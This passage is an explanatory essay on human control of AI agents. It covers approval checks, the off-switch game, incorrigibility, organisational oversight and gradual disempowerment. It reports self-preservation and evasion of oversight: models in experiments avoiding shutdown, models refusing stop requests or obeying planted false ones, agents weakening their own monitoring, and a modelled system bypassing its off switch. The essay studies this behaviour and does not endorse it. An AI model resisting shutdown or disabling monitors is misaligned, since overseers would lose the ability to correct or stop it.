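| Davidovic | For safety, the method with fewer errors is better. For democratic legitimacy, the people affected need some control too. | Depends on the purpose |
| Manheim and Homewood | The check prevents failures, so it is a form of control. It is not a human overseer. | Preserved as control, but not as human oversight |
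| Hepworth and colleagues | The programmer set the purpose, and the agent should report if it cannot stay within the limits. | Preserved if the limits reflect what the programmer intended |

For programming, the more permissive answers are convincing. A person who catches only one dangerous command in seven loses little control by no longer reviewing each one, and can use the time to examine the plan and set limits. But the programmer keeps control only by doing this work. Someone who gives the agent a vague request and accepts whatever comes back has handed over the large decisions as well as the small ones.

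The same reasoning does not carry over easily to weapons. An automated second check might reduce mistaken attacks, which would be a good reason to add one. But Article 36 asked for a person who makes a moral judgement about each attack and could choose otherwise, and even a very low error rate would not meet that requirement.

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The programmer then has to judge requests that were not settled by the agent and the check, perhaps after hours away from the work. Bainbridge's operators needed up to half an hour to get a feel for the plant before they took over. A programmer who answers the first prompt within seconds probably does not understand what the agent has been doing.

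## How control is lost in the system and the organisation

A rested, skilled programmer who read every prompt from an AI agent could still lack control. The agent might behave in a way nobody could have predicted, or finish hundreds of actions before anyone could respond. The programmer's employer might have settled the important questions before the work began. In theory, the agent might also resist an attempt to stop it.

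### Behaviour that experience does not predict

Nobody can inspect a learned model and find the rule it follows, and a model's written account of its reasoning may leave out factors that affected its output. Operators therefore predict what a system will do mostly from its past behaviour, which works as long as new cases resemble old ones.

Researchers disagree about how an AI system will behave in situations that did not come up during training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a pessimistic mathematical model by Krakovna and Kramar. In this model, training determines what a system does only in the situations it covered. In other situations, the system is equally likely to pursue any goal that would have led to the best behaviour in training. Thorstad gives the example of a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes. Under the model, it would have at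 most an even chance of not stealing an unattended pet albino snake.

Thorstad rejects this as a description of current systems, which learn general ideas such as theft and apply them, imperfectly, to new cases. The remaining failures are still a problem for operators. People would soon learn not to rely on a system that always failed in new conditions, but one that usually works gives them good reason to rely on it and little warning of when it will fail.

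An update can also make an operator's experience out of date, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose software misreads 50 of every 1,000 scans, and 30 of these errors involve patients with metal implants. A doctor who knows this rereads every scan that shows an implant and corrects all 30, which leaves 20 errors. The next version misreads 40 of every 1,000 scans, but only 5 of these errors involve implants. If the doctor keeps rereading the same scans as before, 35 errors remain.

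Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, points out that reconfiguring an AI system changes the conditions of oversight, so managers have to tell staff about the change. For example, a hospital that reconfigures its scan-reading AI could run the old and new versions on the same past scans and show the doctor which ones each version gets wrong.

### Too many actions to follow

People who use many autonomous processes at once, as in a smart home, do not have the time or capacity to watch each one continuously. Herrmann gives this as a reason to design for occasional intervention. But people can intervene only if a problem develops slowly enough for them to notice it.

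Suppose a retailer runs 50 purchasing agents, and each places a £40 order every two seconds. Together they place 25 orders and spend £1,000 a second. If a faulty price list leads to bad orders and an alert employee takes ten seconds to notice and press pause, the retailer has spent £10,000. To keep the loss to £2,000, it would have to limit the agents to 5 orders a second, and the same work would take five times as long.

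Competition makes such limits hard to keep. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall behind rivals that gave AI more control. They also think AI labour is likely to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Their prediction is based on incentives, but a company that loses £10,000 at a time also has an incentive to slow down. That incentive is weaker when the losses fall on customers or the public.

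When many agents work together, a mistake can be hard to trace even if the agents are slowed down. One agent might misreport the stock in a warehouse, a second might order replacements, and a third might cut prices to clear the surplus. An employee who examined only the third agent would find that it had responded sensibly to the information it received. The employee would have to follow the whole chain to find the mistake.

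### Decisions made before the operator arrives

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark wrote with contributions from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. It defines human agency as the capacity to do three things:

- understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context;
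- deliberate and choose suitable actions in time;
- act in a way that can affect how people use the system.

The toolkit divides a military system's life into nine stages, from before development to review and retirement. Purchasing, testing and training all come before use in combat, although the stages need not follow a strict order.

Decisions made at earlier stages can limit an operator's control. Suppose an army orders software that suggests targets. Officials decide that it will show one recommendation instead of several options. Buyers accept a contract that keeps the manufacturer's test results secret, and the army's own testers try the software only in open country. Later, an officer in a city has ten minutes to consider a recommendation. The officer has time to deliberate and can reject the target, but cannot compare it with others or find out how often the software errs in cities.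 Like the dermatologist, the officer is missing facts and could not get them by being more careful.

The AutoPractices Project's toolkit recommends setting limits on a system's use early and keeping people at different stages in contact with one another. With that contact, the testers in this case could have told the officer's unit that they had never tried the software in a city. The toolkit also recommends continuous training and asks organisations to write their own concrete plans. It warns that some current practices seem to lead people to accept weaker human agency without anyone intending it. The recommendations draw on its contributors' experience, so an army that adopts them would still need to test whether its officers make better decisions.

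Organisations can also weaken control while the system is in use. Herrmann and Pfeiffer developed the idea of "keeping the organisation in the loop" from research on predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when machines will need repair. An engineer can question a forecast only if the organisation allows it and the schedule leaves time. Herrmann adds that managers must prepare staff to reject or change AI results, encourage them to do so and protect them when they do. Managers should also make clear who may intervene and under what conditions.

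People who overrule a system need protection because their employer can grant them that power and then penalise them for using it. Suppose a bank lets its loan officers overrule software that refuses applications. One officer finds 20 refused applicants who seem reliable, and expects 19 of them to repay. The bank would earn £1,000 on each good loan and lose £8,000 on the bad one, so approving all 20 would bring in £11,000. But the bank reviews officers' decisions only when a loan fails, so the officer would be reprimanded for the bad loan and get no credit for the other 19. If the officer let the refusals stand, nobody would learn that those 19 applicants would have repaid. The safest choice for the officer is therefore never to overrule the software.

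The bank could instead judge the 20 loans as a group and compare them with loans that the software approved. This would still catch an officer who overrules the software badly, as some might. Herrmann acknowledges that involving humans does not always produce better results than letting AI lead, and that researchers still need to learn what makes employees willing to exercise oversight.

### The off-switch game

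A stop control works only if the system doesn't interfere with it. Some researchers worry that almost any goal could give a machine a reason to interfere, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't finish its task while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple game to work out when a robot does better by leaving its off switch alone. The robot can take an action at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain how good the action would be.

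Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, the expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

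Now suppose the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains 10 when the human correctly approves a good action and loses 10 when the human wrongly approves a bad one, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot acted at once, it would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so it gains by waiting only if the human errs less often than that. The same calculation shows that a more confident robot needs a better judge:

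| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

Tired reviewers therefore miss errors and also weaken a robot's incentive to wait for them. A robot that was completely certain its action was good would have no reason to wait for anyone who ever made a mistake.

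The paper models human error more realistically than a fixed error rate would, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It also accepts that a robot should sometimes not defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Designers cannot solve the problem just by making a robot uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

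### What the game assumes

The game assumes that the robot is already trying to benefit the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem, and an ordinary programming mistake could make the assumption false. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system with a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its measure of what is valuable. Half of the faulty cases lead to a loss of 50, so the average loss across all cases is 2.5, more than the 2 that the system could gain at best. Telling the faulty system to shut down does not help, because its measure ranks the harmful action highest whatever the human says.

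A switch that forced the system to shut down made the average result positive again. But when Carey gave the system a way around the point where the switch worked, the faulty version took it. This supports Nadella's recommendation to put limits outside the model, provided the model can't get around them.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

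| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The person gets a better average result when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, but has less control over it.

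If the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, it could leave every decision to them without making the results worse. Garber and colleagues also show that partial remedies, such as letting the two exchange a limited amount of information or giving the person more information, can make the assistant defer less often.

The robot also has to understand the human's answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking would therefore stop being worthwhile if Rob misheard yes as no, or no as yes, more than about once in 80 times.

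Neth adds that some machines might not value more information. For example, if designers build one to give special weight to the worst outcome, it may avoid asking because the answer could mislead it. The game also has only one round, and the robot loses nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

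### What current systems do when told to stop

The game does not show that real systems resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that even if survival would help a system achieve one goal, its other goals may include respecting what people want. A request to stop also suggests that continuing could do harm, which gives a system with such goals another reason to comply.

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. In one by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models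 by making the instructions clearer, so at least some of the resistance may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models that could verify whether a stop request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the type of work. One model's failure rate was 0.9 per cent in one setting and 11.7 per cent in another, so compliance in one kind of work does not guarantee compliance elsewhere. The models' stated reasons for not complying were often doubts about the request or an intention to finish the task.

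Most of the models complied less often when they had no way to verify requests. Some also obeyed false requests that the researchers had hidden in files, so a model that stops for anyone is also vulnerable. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe.

One proposed remedy is to train systems to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues in which software agents collected coins in a simple game and learned not to prefer longer games. Such an agent has less reason to avoid shutdown, but it will also pass up extra time that would be useful.

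### Losing control without losing a switch

A society could lose control even if people supervised every AI system in it, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought.
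3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. AI also pursues more effectively whatever institutions already reward, including things that harm people.
5. The effects spread. For example, companies can use their wealth to change laws and then become wealthier.
6. People could eventually be unable to influence important decisions or even meet their basic needs.

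A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to attack a crowd. This check on the government would weaken if machines did their work.

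Control can be lost this way even when every system obeys. Suppose every company in a town replaces most of its staff with AI agents. Each agent tracks its manager's reasons, and each manager can stop it at any time. The residents have still lost their wages and their power to strike, and the town has lost much of its tax revenue. No single manager can reverse this, and one who rehired people might lose business to competitors.

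One objection is that institutions keep one another in check, so a government could tax the companies and support the residents. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the residents would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Support payments are therefore not a complete solution, but voters would not necessarily lose control of the government. Pensioners, for instance, keep political influence after they stop working because they can still vote, although their position might be less secure if hardly anyone else worked.

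Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that slows or reverses the trend. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which may stop the trend, change its direction or lead to open conflict. The residents might strike while the companies still needed half of them, or elect a government that limited automation.

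Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest, and that competition between countries would put those that held back at a disadvantage. Their argument is more convincing for a late stage, when people have already lost much of their influence, than for an early one. Jedlička shows that a steady decline is not inevitable, but does not show that resistance would succeed or come in time.

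The evidence on both sides consists mostly of historical comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. If these figures rose for years while voters could still change policy and most people could still earn a living, the argument would look weaker. If human influence fell as the figures rose, people would be warned while they might still be able to act.
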